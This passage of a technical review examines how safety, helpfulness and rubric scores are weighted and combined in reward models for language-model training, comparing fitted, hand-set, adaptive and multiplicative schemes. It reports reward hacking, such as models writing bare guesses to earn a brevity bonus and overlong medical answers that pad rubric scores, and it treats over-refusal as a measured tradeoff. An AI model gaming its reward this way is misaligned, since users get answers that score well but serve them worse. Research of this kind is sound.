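where τ controls how strongly entropy counts. A very large τ gives equal weights, and a τ close to zero gives almost all the weight to the rule with the lowest entropy. Li and colleagues use τ = 2, which is fairly mild. If the two rules in the example above were the only ones, their weights would be 0.73 and 0.27.

One of the ten rules, "The response should condemn violence", had notably high entropy. Most good answers have no reason to condemn violence, so a grader has no clear basis for scoring them on this rule. High entropy may often mean that a rule doesn't apply to most prompts or is poorly worded. If so, rewriting the rule might help more than reducing its weight.

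### Would fitting give the same weights?

Li and colleagues also argue that fitting the weights to preferences would give high-entropy rules almost no weight. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, the slope of the loss with respect to a rule's weight is

∂L/∂wₖ = Σ Dᵢ × [sₖ(A) − sₖ(B)],

summed over all the pairs. Dᵢ is a number between −1 and 1 that depends on how wrong the current prediction is for pair i. If a rule's scores have nothing to do with which response people preferred, the positive and negative terms cancel. The slope is then close to zero, and a weight that starts near zero stays there.

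This is correct for a rule whose scores are unrelated to people's preferences, but a high-entropy rule can also predict preferences perfectly. A grader could use ten scores equally often, which gives the highest possible entropy for ten scores, and still put every response in the right order. Conversely, a rule that gives every response the same score has zero entropy and would get the largest weight, even though it can't distinguish better responses from worse ones. Li and colleagues consider constant scores unlikely from a capable grader, and such scores wouldn't change any ranking anyway. Still, they observed the link between entropy and accuracy in particular graders and rules, and the proof doesn't establish it.

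The proof also supports fitting at least as much as it supports the formula. If an optimizer would give useless rules almost no weight anyway, a team that has preference data doesn't need entropy as a substitute for fitting. The formula is most useful to a team without such data.

These are the results on RewardBench's safety questions, in percent, for the same kind of model with different weights:

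| Weights | All safety questions | Questions a model should not answer (136) | Harmless questions that sound dangerous (250) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENCORE | 88.5 | 91.9 | 72.4 |
| Gate trained on preferences | 86.0 | 77.2 | 73.6 |
| Equal | 85.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| Random | 84.2 | 81.6 | 65.3 |
| One random rule | 76.4 | 66.4 | 53.6 |

ENCORE beat equal weights by about 22 of the 740 comparisons, and 17 of those come from the 136 questions in the middle column. Random weights were only 1.3 points worse than equal ones, so the exact weights made little difference to most comparisons. Dropping nine of the ten rules worsened results much more than using random weights did.

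The table doesn't include a single set of fitted weights used for every prompt, which would have been the most direct test of the formula against fitting. A gate has many more parameters and is easier to overfit. The results also call for caution because Li and colleagues started from Skywork's 8B reward model, which scored 92.7% on these questions in Li's earlier work, higher than any model in the table. The formula may partly have limited the damage from the new training data.

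In a repeat of the test with a different starting model, ENCORE scored 83.1%, against 77.7% for equal weights. However, the category scores listed for ENCORE in that test average 87.3% rather than 83.1%, and they are identical to those from another experiment, so at least one of these figures is probably wrong.

### Hand-set weights in OpenAI's experiments

The experiments by Mu and colleagues are more informative about safety training because they involved training a language model with the weights. In an appendix, Mu and colleagues report replacing the fitted weights with ones they chose themselves: 1 for the "ideal" class of response, 1/3 for "minimum acceptable style", −1/3 for both "unacceptable" and "illogical", and −1 for "disallowed". In a second run, they multiplied all the chosen weights by ten.

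They tested this on a model trained with about 0.5% as much compute as their largest. The results, in percent, were:

| | Not unsafe | No over-refusal | F1 | Ideal refusal style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted weights | 94.5 | 93.7 | 94.1 | 76.7 |
| Hand-set weights | 96.2 | 90.3 | 93.1 | 2.9 |
| Hand-set weights × 10 | 98.6 | 87.7 | 92.9 | 67.5 |

(The original table appears to have the labels of the first two columns swapped. The labels here follow the paper's text, which says that the hand-set weights led to more over-refusal and could lead to higher safety.)

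The fitted weights have the highest F1 score, but the lead is only 1.0 to 1.2 points, with standard errors of 0.8 and 0.9. These standard errors come from five checkpoints near the end of one training run, so they don't include variation between runs.

Going down the table, each of the three models is safer than the last but over-refuses more. Compared with the fitted weights, the larger hand-set weights make the model 4.1 points safer and add 6.0 points of over-refusal. On these two measures, someone who considers unsafe output more than about 1.5 times as bad as over-refusal would prefer the hand-set weights. The fitted weights may just reflect a different tradeoff between safety and over-refusal.

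The difference in refusal style is too large to explain this way. With the smaller hand-set weights, only 2.9% of refusals had the ideal style, probably because the weights were too small compared with the reward model's scores. An ideal refusal gets 1 point and one with style flaws gets 1/3, a gap of only 0.67 points. If the reward model scores a wordy or judgmental refusal a full point higher than an ideal one, the flawed refusal still gets the higher total. Disallowed content scores 2 points below an ideal refusal, which was evidently enough to prevent most of it.

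The model's starting point supports this explanation. After fine-tuning on ideal responses, but before reinforcement learning, 56.2% of its refusals had the ideal style. If the hand-set runs began from the same model, then reinforcement learning with the smaller weights removed most of that style. Multiplying the weights by ten raised the ideal refusal's advantage under the rules to 6.7 points, and the model kept most of the ideal style.

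An optimizer with access to the reward model's scores can find a suitable scale without trial runs, which is probably the strongest practical argument these results offer for fitting the weights. But a person could also find a decent scale by trying a few multiples, and Mu and colleagues tried only 1 and 10. They call these settings "underoptimized" and "overoptimized", so they don't seem to have been looking for the best hand-set weights. A multiple of 3 or 5 might have done as well as the fitted weights.

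The two rewards also differ in more than how their weights were chosen. The fitted reward uses around 20 scores for each type of prompt, with separate weights for each type, while the hand-set reward uses only the five class scores, with the same weights for every type. Some of the advantage in style could come from the extra scores, such as the one for apologies. Fitting weights to the five class scores alone would have separated the effect of fitting from the effect of the extra scores.

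The need for data is a weak argument against fitting weights, at least in this setting. Software generated and ranked the examples, and Mu and colleagues found that about 300 prompts for each response type were enough for a low ranking error.

### Weights that a judge writes for each task

In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) compared fixed weights with weights that a language model wrote for each task. They trained agents, which are language models that use tools such as web search or file management. The reward combines four scores: whether the agent uses tools safely, gives them safe inputs, produces a safe final response, and helps the user. GPT-5.1 wrote the detailed criteria for each task.

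In one version, GPT-5.1 also decided how much each of the four scores should count for that particular task. In the other, the researchers used the same weights for every task of a given type. When all four scores apply, these are their shares of the total weight:

| Type of task | Tool use | Tool inputs | Final response | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 50% | 8% | 42% | 0% |
| Sensitive | 29% | 24% | 18% | 29% |
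| Benign | 11% | 11% | 11% | 67% |

This works like a gate with three hand-written settings. Helpfulness makes up two thirds of the reward on a benign task and none of it on a harmful one. Someone has to label each task by type, but Loye and colleagues already knew the types because they had generated the tasks that way.

Across three models, the fixed weights gave safety scores 0.1 to 3.0 points higher than the judge's weights, and tool-use scores between 1.0 point lower and 0.8 points higher. Loye and colleagues kept the fixed weights, mainly because they are simpler and easier to reproduce. They repeated runs with new random seeds only when training had clearly failed, so differences this small could be due to chance.

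Neither set of weights came from an optimizer, so the experiment isn't evidence against fitting. It does suggest that asking a strong model to judge importance case by case adds little once the weights depend on the type of task. The model may be good at identifying tasks where privacy matters more, but it has no information about which scores are noisy or which mistakes the agent tends to make.

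Removing a score altogether had larger effects. Without the score for the final response, the safety of the Qwen3-8B agent fell by 12.0 points, from 84.1% to 72.1%. Without the score for tool use, it fell by 5.7 points. Removing the score for tool inputs raised measured safety by 6.2 points but made the agent 3.8 points worse at using tools. Removing a score is the same as giving it a weight of zero, so weights can matter. But the experiment suggests that two reasonable sets of weights may give similar results, and that the choice of scores deserves at least as much attention as their weights.

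### A weight is not the same as influence

*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a rule's influence depends on both its weight and how differently the grader scores responses that satisfy the rule and responses that don't. A rule given three times the weight of another therefore often doesn't have three times the influence, though its designer probably expects it to.

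Let Y be 1 if a response really satisfies a rule and 0 if it doesn't. Let a be the grader's average score for responses that don't satisfy the rule, and let Δ be the gap between that average and the average for responses that do. Any score can then be written as

s = a + ΔY + e,

where e is the grader's error on that response and averages zero in each group. The difference in total reward between responses A and B is

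R(A) − R(B) = Σ wₖΔₖ [Yₖ(A) − Yₖ(B)] + Σ wₖ [eₖ(A) − eₖ(B)].

The constant a cancels. The designer's weight affects the first sum only through the product wₖΔₖ, so a rule with a small gap has little influence even if its weight is large.

Suppose one rule says that a response must not give meaningful help with violence. This is hard to judge, so the grader gives 0.6 on average to responses that satisfy it and 0.4 to those that don't. Another rule says that a response must not mention a safety policy. This is easy to check, and the averages are 0.95 and 0.05. The designer considers the first rule three times as important and sets the weights to 3 and 1:

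| Response | Violence rule | Policy rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, but mentions a policy | 3 × 0.6 | 1 × 0.05 | 1.85 |
| Helps with violence, but mentions no policy | 3 × 0.4 | 1 × 0.95 | 2.15 |

The harmful response gets the higher reward because the violence rule has an influence of 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, while the policy rule has 1 × 0.9 = 0.9. To give the violence rule three times the policy rule's influence, the designer would have to raise its weight from 3 to 13.5.

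Such a large weight also multiplies the grader's errors. If the grader's score on the violence rule is off by 0.1 for one response, the total is off by 1.35, which is more than the entire influence of the policy rule. A better grader or a clearer rule would help more than a larger weight.

The gaps vary a lot in practice. With Mistral-7B as the grader and scores from 0 to 1, Fan and colleagues found an average gap of 0.71 and a standard deviation of about 0.35. They also measured the gaps exactly, using the correct labels, and rescaled the scores so that every rule had the same gap. After rescaling, the total reward ranked a whole group of responses correctly less often. The rate fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset with Mistral-7B's unrounded scores, and from 37.0% to 22.0% on another dataset with a stronger grader. The most likely reason is that dividing by a small gap enlarges the errors,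 as in the example.

### Equal, official and learned weights

Fan and colleagues then compared three sets of weights on PointRubric, a non-safety dataset with correct labels for each grading criterion. The first set weighted all criteria equally. The second used the dataset's official weights, 3 for essential criteria and 1 for the others. The third came from a small network with 609 parameters that takes the scores for a prompt's responses and outputs a weight for each criterion. They trained the network on separate prompts with the same kind of hinge loss that Mu and colleagues used.

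The test combined two graders with five ways of processing the scores, giving ten settings. Learned weights ranked more groups correctly than equal weights in nine of the ten. The official weights did better than equal weights in four, worse in four and the same in two.

The result for the official weights is surprising because the correct ranking in this test was based on them, so with a perfect grader they would have ranked every group correctly. With real graders, they were no more reliable than ignoring importance. A designer can therefore be completely right about how important each rule is and still choose poor weights. An optimizer has an advantage because it fits the weights to the grader's actual scores.

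Learning the weights mostly brought small improvements, though. The largest was from 56.8% to 62.0%, when the grader's scores were rounded to yes or no. Equal weights produce many ties between rounded scores, and unequal weights can break them. With the grader's raw scores or probabilities, the change ranged from −0.2 to +0.6 points, or from one group fewer to three groups more in a test of about 520.

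Limiting the range of each score sometimes helped more than learning the weights. Fan and colleagues estimated the range from the current group of responses, so that one extreme score couldn't decide the result. With equal weights and Mistral-7B as the grader, the limit raised the share of correctly ranked groups from 75.8% to 80.2%, while learned weights without the limit reached 76.2%. With the stronger grader, the limit alone made the result slightly worse (81.0% against 81.6%), but adding learned weights raised it to 82.9%.

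A model trained with GRPO on the limited scores got 52.2 on a writing benchmark, compared with 45.8 for a model trained on the unlimited scores. Both training runs weighted the scores equally. Nobody trained a model with the learned weights, so it isn't clear whether the better rankings those weights produce would lead to better behavior.

### Moving weight toward what the model still gets wrong

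Weights that are right at the start of training may be wrong later. Once a model nearly always follows a rule, it can learn little more from that rule's score, but it may still need to improve on another rule. Some researchers therefore adjust the weights during training according to the model's current performance. Unlike the multiplier in Safe RLHF, these weights don't depend on a preset limit.

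Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, do this for medical questions. They sort criteria into four levels of importance, from "nice to have" to "contraindication", with starting weights of 4, 5, 6 and 8. They also divide the criteria by how they change when one fact in the prompt changes, such as the patient's age. After each stage of training, a grader checks up to 96 of the model's responses and measures how often they fail each group of criteria. The weight of a criterion is

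w = starting weight × exp(t),

and after each stage, t rises by 0.1 × (the group's error rate − the average error rate).

If the model fails one group of must-have criteria 60% of the time and the average failure rate is 40%, t rises by 0.02 and the weight goes from 6 to about 6.12. For a group with a 20% failure rate, t would fall by 0.02.

Fan and Yoon want to change the emphasis without changing the priorities, so they keep each weight between its starting value divided by 1.2 and its starting value times 1.2. Under this limit alone, a should-have criterion could still rise from 5 to 6 while a must-have one fell from 6 to 5, so a separate constraint keeps the levels in order within each type of criterion. For safety training, this would prevent frequent complaints about tone from outweighing rare but dangerous content.

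The limits also help if the grader is wrong. If it wrongly marks a criterion as failed, that criterion's error rate will stay high however good the model's responses are. Its weight will keep rising, but by no more than 20%.

The complete method raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, by 6.0 to 20.4 points over ordinary GRPO. But it also rewrites unclear criteria, requires evidence in the response before giving credit, and, on some benchmarks, adds a separate question-answering reward. Tests that leave these other parts in place give a better estimate of the effect of fitted weights. For a 4B model, freezing both the weights and the wording of the criteria lowered the score by 3.2 points on a difficult health benchmark and by 4.4 points on questions about dental X-rays. Rewording mattered more on the health benchmark, while the weights mattered more on the dental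 questions. Each result comes from a single training run.

Changing the learning algorithm had an effect of similar size. On the same health benchmark, a variant of GRPO with a fixed rubric scored 13.3%, compared with 10.6% for ordinary GRPO and 13.0% for MetaRubric.

Fan and Yoon also trained a new model from scratch on the final version of the criteria, which they kept fixed. That model scored 9.0% on the health benchmark, lower than ordinary GRPO with the original criteria. The final weights therefore seem to reflect what one model still had to learn at one point in its training, rather than a better estimate of what matters, and they may be a poor guide for another model.

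### SAW: more weight on scores that still vary

He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, use a simpler signal than error rates. They look at how much each score still varies from one response to the next. For each batch of responses, they divide the standard deviation of a score by its mean. This ratio is called the coefficient of variation, or CV. The weight is the score's share of the total:

wₖ = CVₖ / Σⱼ CVⱼ.

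If helpfulness has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.04, its coefficient of variation (CV) is 0.05. If safety has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, its CV is 0.4. Helpfulness then gets a weight of 0.11 and safety gets 0.89. The reasoning is that small differences in a nearly constant score are mostly noise. This noise is especially harmful when training normalizes each score separately, because dividing by a tiny standard deviation makes the noise as large as the real differences in other scores.

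He and colleagues tested the method on two tasks with two scores each. In tool calling, it raised overall accuracy by 0.08 to 1.04 percentage points over equal weights, depending on the model and the learning algorithm. In summarizing Reddit posts, it raised the total score by 0.27 to 0.60 points out of 20. The method did better than equal weights in all six comparisons, but the researchers averaged over repeated evaluations rather than repeated training runs. It added less than 3% to training time. An alternative that calculates a separate gradient for each score more than doubled training time and was no better overall.

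Neither task involved safety, and the method could cause problems there. Take a score that is 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one, and suppose that the CV of helpfulness stays at 0.2:

| Safe responses | CV of the safety score | Weight on safety |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 95% | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| 99.5% | 0.07 | 0.26 |

As harmful responses become rarer, training puts less emphasis on them. That is reasonable if the remaining variation is noise, but one harmful answer in 200 may be what safety training should remove. SAW has no limit like Safe RLHF's, so nobody sets the level of safety the model must reach.

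Adding a constant to a score also changes its CV, as He and colleagues acknowledge. This makes the CV hard to apply to an ordinary reward model, whose zero point is arbitrary. Designers can express priorities by multiplying SAW's weights by fixed weights, but they still have to choose the fixed weights.

### What a decisive safety test would need

The most useful experiment would train the same fine-tuned model several times with the same prompts, grader, rules and reward model, changing only the weights on the safety scores. The experiment would compare equal weights, ENCORE's formula, weights carefully set by hand, fitted weights and perhaps weights that change during training. The hand-set version would need the same full list of scores as the fitted one, unlike the five classes that Mu and colleagues used.

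To make the comparison fair, the people setting weights by hand could also look at the ranked examples the optimizer uses and try several overall scales. This would make hand-setting more like slow fitting, but it would show whether the optimizer finds anything a careful person would miss. The final test would need separate examples, since people can overfit too.

For each method, the researchers should multiply the rule weights by several factors and plot safety against over-refusal. One method would be clearly better if it refused fewer harmless requests at every level of safety. With only one model per method, a difference in F1 might just mean that one model is more cautious. The judges of the final responses should also be independent of the grader that supplied the reward.

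Finally, the researchers would need to repeat the training with different random seeds. If F1 varied between runs with a standard deviation of one point, they would need about 16 runs per method for an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference. A few runs would be enough to detect a difference of three or four points. Repeating the training would be expensive with a frontier model but not with a small open one. Fan and colleagues trained a 7B model with three seeds for each way of processing the scores, and the standard deviations on their writing benchmark were below half a point on a scale from 10 to 100.

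## Whether a weighted sum is the right way to combine safety scores

In a weighted sum, a high score on one rule can make up for a low score on another. This is reasonable for many qualities, since a reader may well accept a slightly duller answer if it is clearer. But few people would accept dangerous advice because it was polite and suggested further reading.

Suppose someone describes crushing chest pain. The most important rule, with a weight of 3, is that the response must tell them to call an ambulance. Six easier rules, such as explaining possible causes and asking about medication, have a weight of 1 each. One response satisfies all six but never mentions an ambulance, and gets 6 points. This dangerous response scores higher than one that tells the user to call an ambulance and satisfies two of the easier rules, which gets 5 points.

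Raising the critical weight from 3 to 5 reverses this result, to 7 points against 6. But if the designers later add four more easy rules and only the dangerous response satisfies them, it wins again by 10 to 7. A response that breaks the critical rule is certain to lose to one that follows it only if the critical weight is larger than any lead the first response can build on the other scores. Designers can calculate a large enough weight if every score has a maximum, but an ordinary reward model's score has none.

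A very large weight also leaves the other scores with little influence. If a critical rule has a weight of 100 and one response in a GRPO group of eight breaks it, the group's standard deviation is about 33 points. A one-point difference between two safe responses is then only 0.03 standard deviations, so the model learns almost nothing from that group about which safe responses are better.

### Medical answers trained on a sum

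*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested whether this happens in practice. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on medical questions, most of which came with 20 to 30 rules. A grader checked each rule separately, and the reward was the weighted sum of the results. They then measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations. Coverage is how well a response meets the detailed criteria for its question, which resemble the training rules. Appropriateness is how well it meets a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on, such as stating an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it.

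The researchers also trained versions that kept the rules word for word but combined them differently. In one, the grader gave a single verdict on each group of related rules, which counted only if all of them held. In another, it read the whole list and gave one overall score. These are the averages over three training runs:

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
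| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, critical rules tripled | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same rules, in groups that must all hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same rules, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups (ProRubric) | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Training on the sum improved coverage but more than halved appropriateness. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

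The researchers could see the problem before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming an extra item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. When the rules were grouped, naming an item no longer raised the reward.

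Grouping works because it changes how much each improvement is rewarded. Suppose a group has two easy rules, which the model satisfies 90% of the time, and a hard one, which it satisfies 30% of the time. If the rules are independent, the model satisfies all three with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3. Improving the hard rule by one percentage point raises this probability by 0.81 points, while improving an easy rule by the same amount raises it by 0.27. In a sum with equal weights, both improvements add the same reward, so training would tend to improve the easy rules first.

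ProRubric, the researchers' own method, also rewrites each group as a short description that includes a reason a response would fail, such as delaying urgent care. The reward is still a weighted sum, but over two to five groups. A response can therefore make up for failing one group by passing another.

The version most relevant to this debate tripled the weight of critical rules, removed rules about formatting and duplicates, and penalized needless tests. If the original weights were roughly equal, this raised the critical rules' share of the positive weight from about 14% to 38%. The changes brought no benefit, but the researchers chose the weights by hand, and an optimizer might have found better ones if its ranked examples had included long answers without the key advice.

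Grouping also didn't repair all the damage, since no version trained with reinforcement learning got back to the untrained model's appropriateness. Two language models that compared answers without seeing any criteria disagreed. One preferred ProRubric's answers to the untrained model's in about two thirds of the decided cases, while the other preferred the untrained model's in 80%. Adding scores isn't always harmful, since training on the sum raised appropriateness by 16.0 points on writing tasks. It probably did more harm with the medical rules because a response could satisfy many of them just by mentioning something.

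### How large the main weight has to be

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, calculated when a larger weight is enough. They consider a main score that is hard to earn, such as one for a correct answer, and an auxiliary score that is easy to earn, such as one for brevity. Both are either 0 or 1. A model that goes for the auxiliary score always gets it. A model that goes for the main score succeeds with probability ρ. (Responses that earn both scores add the same amount to each side, so they don't affect the comparison.)

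Going for the auxiliary score earns its full weight, while going for the main score earns ρ times the main weight on average. Training therefore favors the main goal only if

main weight / auxiliary weight > 1/ρ.

The main weight has to be more than twice the auxiliary weight if the model succeeds half the time, and more than 100 times the auxiliary weight if it succeeds 1% of the time.

This threshold is exact for learning algorithms that follow the average reward. GRPO shifts it by dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose half the responses attempt the main goal and 10% of those attempts succeed. Then 66% of groups of eight contain no success. The only rewards in such a group are zero and the auxiliary weight. After the division, GRPO reinforces the responses with the auxiliary score equally strongly whether that weight is 0.5 or 0.001.

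Li and colleagues calculated the ratio needed under GRPO with groups of eight, for a case where no response can earn both scores:

| ρ | 1/ρ | GRPO, if the model mostly attempts the main goal at first | GRPO, if it mostly goes for the auxiliary score at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | just above 1 | just above 1 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 4.8 | none up to 1,000 |

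GRPO works at lower ratios than the formula requires when the main goal is easy, but it can fail at ratios that meet the formula when the goal is hard. At ρ = 0.2 or below, no ratio up to 1,000 worked from either starting point. The thresholds were closer to 1/ρ when responses had a 10% chance of earning both scores and few initially targeted the auxiliary score. Real training data mixes easy and hard prompts, so a ratio that works for most prompts can fail on the hardest.

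Li and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems with an extra score for answers under 200 tokens. With correctness as the only score, the model solved 63.4% of test problems within four attempts. Weighting the two scores equally reduced this to 22.0%, because the model learned to write only a guess. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 gave 21.3%. In another test, the extra score rewarded negative answers, right or wrong. With the same weights, the 4B model solved 61.6% of problems, but a 1.7B model solved only 4.0%.

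Their solution makes the main score a condition for any reward:

R = main × (1 + b × auxiliary) / (1 + b),

where b is the size of the bonus for also earning the auxiliary score. With b = 1, a wrong answer gets 0, a correct but long one gets 0.5, and a correct and short one gets 1. The 4B model then solved 58.1% of problems, and its answers were 44% shorter than those of the model trained on correctness alone.

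None of these experiments concerned harmful requests, and applying the method to them is not straightforward. Suppose safety is the condition and helpfulness the bonus. With b = 1, a refusal reliably scores 0.5, while a helpful answer scores 1 if it is safe and 0 if it isn't. The model therefore does better by refusing unless the answer has more than a 50% chance of being safe. With b = 3, the break-even point is 25%. The condition stops helpfulness from making up for harm within a response, but b, which someone has to choose, still determines how cautious the model becomes.

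### Rules that depend on other rules

Some rules should count only if another one holds. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a response that earns credit for using evidence even though its facts are wrong. The problem affects penalties too, since a response shouldn't lose points for omitting a medical caveat if it gives no medical advice. The class scores of Mu and colleagues dealt with a similar problem, in which a response apologizes and then gives a bomb recipe.

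Lv and colleagues use a more general method called GEAR. Before training, a language model maps which of a prompt's rules depend on which others. Each rule score is then reduced according to how well the rules it depends on are satisfied:

adjusted score = own score × [q + (1 − q) × k],

where q is the adjusted score of the rule it depends on, and k is the share of the credit that remains if that rule fails. A rule that depends on several others has one such factor for each. The researchers set k to 0.6 for weak dependencies, 0.2 for strong ones, and 0 where the other rule decides whether this one applies at all.

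Suppose the score for using evidence is 0.9, the score for accurate facts is 0.3, and the dependency is strong. The adjusted evidence score is 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 0.40. The reward is the weighted sum of the adjusted scores.

GEAR raised the average score on medical, writing and legal tasks from 66.4 to 72.6 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 66.6 to 73.9 for Llama-3.1-8B, both trained with GRPO. In the medical test, a version with randomly rearranged dependencies did slightly worse than the plain sum, so the improvement came from the actual relations between the rules.

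Better-written rules achieved more than half of GEAR's improvement without a new formula. When the researchers wrote each dependency into the rule itself and then used a plain sum, the average over both models rose from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for GEAR. A designer who wants to keep the weighted sum could start by rewriting "uses evidence" as "uses evidence to support accurate claims".

### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

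A product makes it impossible to compensate for a score of zero. OpenAI's safe-completion training for GPT-5 uses

R = h × s,

where the helpfulness score h and the safety score s both run from 0 to 1. Yuan and colleagues count two kinds of helpfulness. A response can help directly by doing what the user asked, or indirectly by explaining a refusal and offering safer alternatives. Without the indirect kind, every safe response to a request that the model must refuse would get a reward close to zero, and the model would have little reason to prefer a useful refusal to a curt one.

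When neither score is zero, a high score can still partly compensate for a low one in the product. An extremely helpful answer with a borderline safety score gets 1.0 × 0.6 = 0.6, more than a fully safe answer with a helpfulness of 0.5. The logarithm of the product is log h + log s, so the product ranks responses in the same order as an equally weighted sum of the logarithms. Designers who wanted safety to count twice as much could square s, which would lower the borderline answer to 0.36. They could also fit that exponent to ranked examples, as they would fit a weight.

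Another drawback is that a severe violation gets zero, the same as a harmless but useless response. Suppose a detailed answer has a helpfulness of 0.9, a 60% chance of being fully safe and a 40% chance of being a severe violation. Its average reward is 0.54, higher than the 0.5 that a cautious answer always gets. If severe violations got −1 instead, the detailed answer would average 0.14.

Yuan and colleagues compared safe completions with OpenAI's earlier refusal training, using two models that differed only in their safety training. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer on ambiguous requests and about equally safe on clearly harmless or malicious ones. Its safe responses were also more helpful, especially to malicious requests, where they scored more than a point higher on a scale from 1 to 4. Some of that gain arises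 because the scale gives a plain refusal the lowest score.

Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy reached similar conclusions. On 2,000 prompts related to illicit behavior, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's, and rated a third fewer of the safe-completion model's responses as clearly unsafe. They found the safe-completion model's response more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model's more helpful 30% of the time.

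On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the two models were equally safe, and the safe-completion model was about half a point more helpful. Of GPT-5's unsafe responses to these prompts, 14.7% were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% for the older o3, though GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways.

These results support safe completions as a whole, but they provide little evidence on whether multiplying is better than adding. The new training also used different fine-tuning examples and, unlike the old training, rewarded partial answers. A weighted sum with the same graded safety score and the same definition of helpfulness might have done as well, but Yuan and colleagues didn't test one.

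### Transforming the scores before adding them

An earlier method keeps the addition but changes the scores first. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, define a response as good on some quality if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability of this as σ(r − r_ref), where r is the response's score and r_ref is the reference's. Their reward is

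R = Σ log σ(rᵢ − r_ref,ᵢ).

Adding the logarithms of the probabilities gives the logarithm of their product. If the judgments about each quality are independent, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good on every quality.

Suppose one response has a 90% chance of beating the reference on helpfulness and a 90% chance on harmlessness, while another has chances of 99% and 45%. For each response, the ordinary reward-model scores add up to 4.4 above the references. The probability of being good on both is 81% for the first response and 45% for the second, so the new reward is clearly higher for the balanced response. Once a score is well above its reference, raising it further adds almost nothing to the new reward.

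Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model with this reward and compared the result with training on the best of nine weighted sums. The transformed scores more often improved both qualities at once, at every level of drift from the starting model. The model trained on them also used fewer stock phrases that a reward model scores highly, such as advice to see a therapist.

The references set the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, as weights would. With a lower reference for helpfulness, helpfulness stops mattering sooner and training concentrates on harmlessness. The researchers still had to choose this balance, and they set a higher reference for helpfulness after finding that the best weighted sum gave it slightly more weight.

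The transformation also requires graded scores to have any effect. Li and colleagues point out that if every score is 0 or 1 and the same transformation applies to each, the transformed total is the plain sum shifted and stretched. GRPO removes both changes, so training is identical to training on the plain sum.

### When one wrong verdict decides everything

Weighted sums tolerate grader mistakes better than strict conditions do. Suppose a reward requires ten rules to hold and the grader is right about each one 95% of the time, with independent errors. A perfect response then passes only about 60% of the time. With an equally weighted sum, one wrong verdict lowers its score by only a tenth.

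Strict conditions can also leave the model with nothing to learn from. If a model satisfies each of ten rules 80% of the time, independently, 11% of its responses satisfy all ten. In groups of eight responses, 40% of the groups then contain none that do. Under GRPO, those groups have no effect on the model, even if some responses satisfied nine rules and others three.

Lv and colleagues tested a strict version that gave rules no credit when the rules they depended on failed. It did worse than the plain sum with both models, scoring 64.0 against 66.4 and 64.1 against 66.6. They attribute this to noisy grading, which fits how the strict version and GEAR handle close calls. In the example about evidence, if a strict condition had a cut-off of 0.5, moving the accuracy score from 0.45 to 0.55 would raise the adjusted score from 0 to 0.9. GEAR would raise it only from 0.50 to 0.58. In cases that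 people had labeled, the strict version kept 23% of the credit that responses deserved, and GEAR kept 65%.

Li and colleagues also tried rewarding only mathematics answers that were both correct and short. The 4B model solved 21.9% of problems, no better than with the plain sum. Full solutions were usually too long to be rewarded, while a bare guess was occasionally right and received the reward.

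Strict rule groups did better in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, probably because the grader judged each group as a whole instead of making many separate decisions that all had to be right. The researchers also tried putting every rule into a single group. About two thirds of the GRPO groups then had identical rewards, but coverage fell by only 1.5 points and appropriateness didn't fall. Giving each rule group partial credit worked about as well as all-or-nothing verdicts. The benefit seems to come from judging related rules together, and designers can get it without strict conditions.

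Keeping graded scores seems to help in safety training too. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) used a safety grader's probability directly as the reward. This reduced the success rate of attacks on a Llama model to about 15% or less on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Converting the probability to a yes-or-no score weakened the effect. The graded reward also made the Llama model less helpful, but adding a helpfulness score on benign and general prompts mostly fixed this. The added score didn't apply to the dangerous prompts, so helpfulness could not make up for harm on them.

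Designers can also use a condition for a few critical rules and a sum for the rest. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) sharply reduces the reward if any bottom-line score is close to zero, and combines the other scores in a weighted average with weights set by experts. Combining the two methods makes the most sense when graders can judge the critical rules reliably. They can easily check whether a response tells the user to call an ambulance. It is harder to judge whether a response "gives no meaningful help with violence", so a strict condition on that rule would often penalize good answers.

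A team with ranked examples can partly test whether it needs a condition by checking whether any set of weights puts the examples in the right order. If none does, a sum of those scores can't express the policy. The sum used by Mu and colleagues passed this kind of test. But the test covers only the kinds of responses in the examples. The medical model learned to write its 11,000-character answers during training, so examples collected beforehand might not have included anything like them.

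## What fitting leaves to the designers

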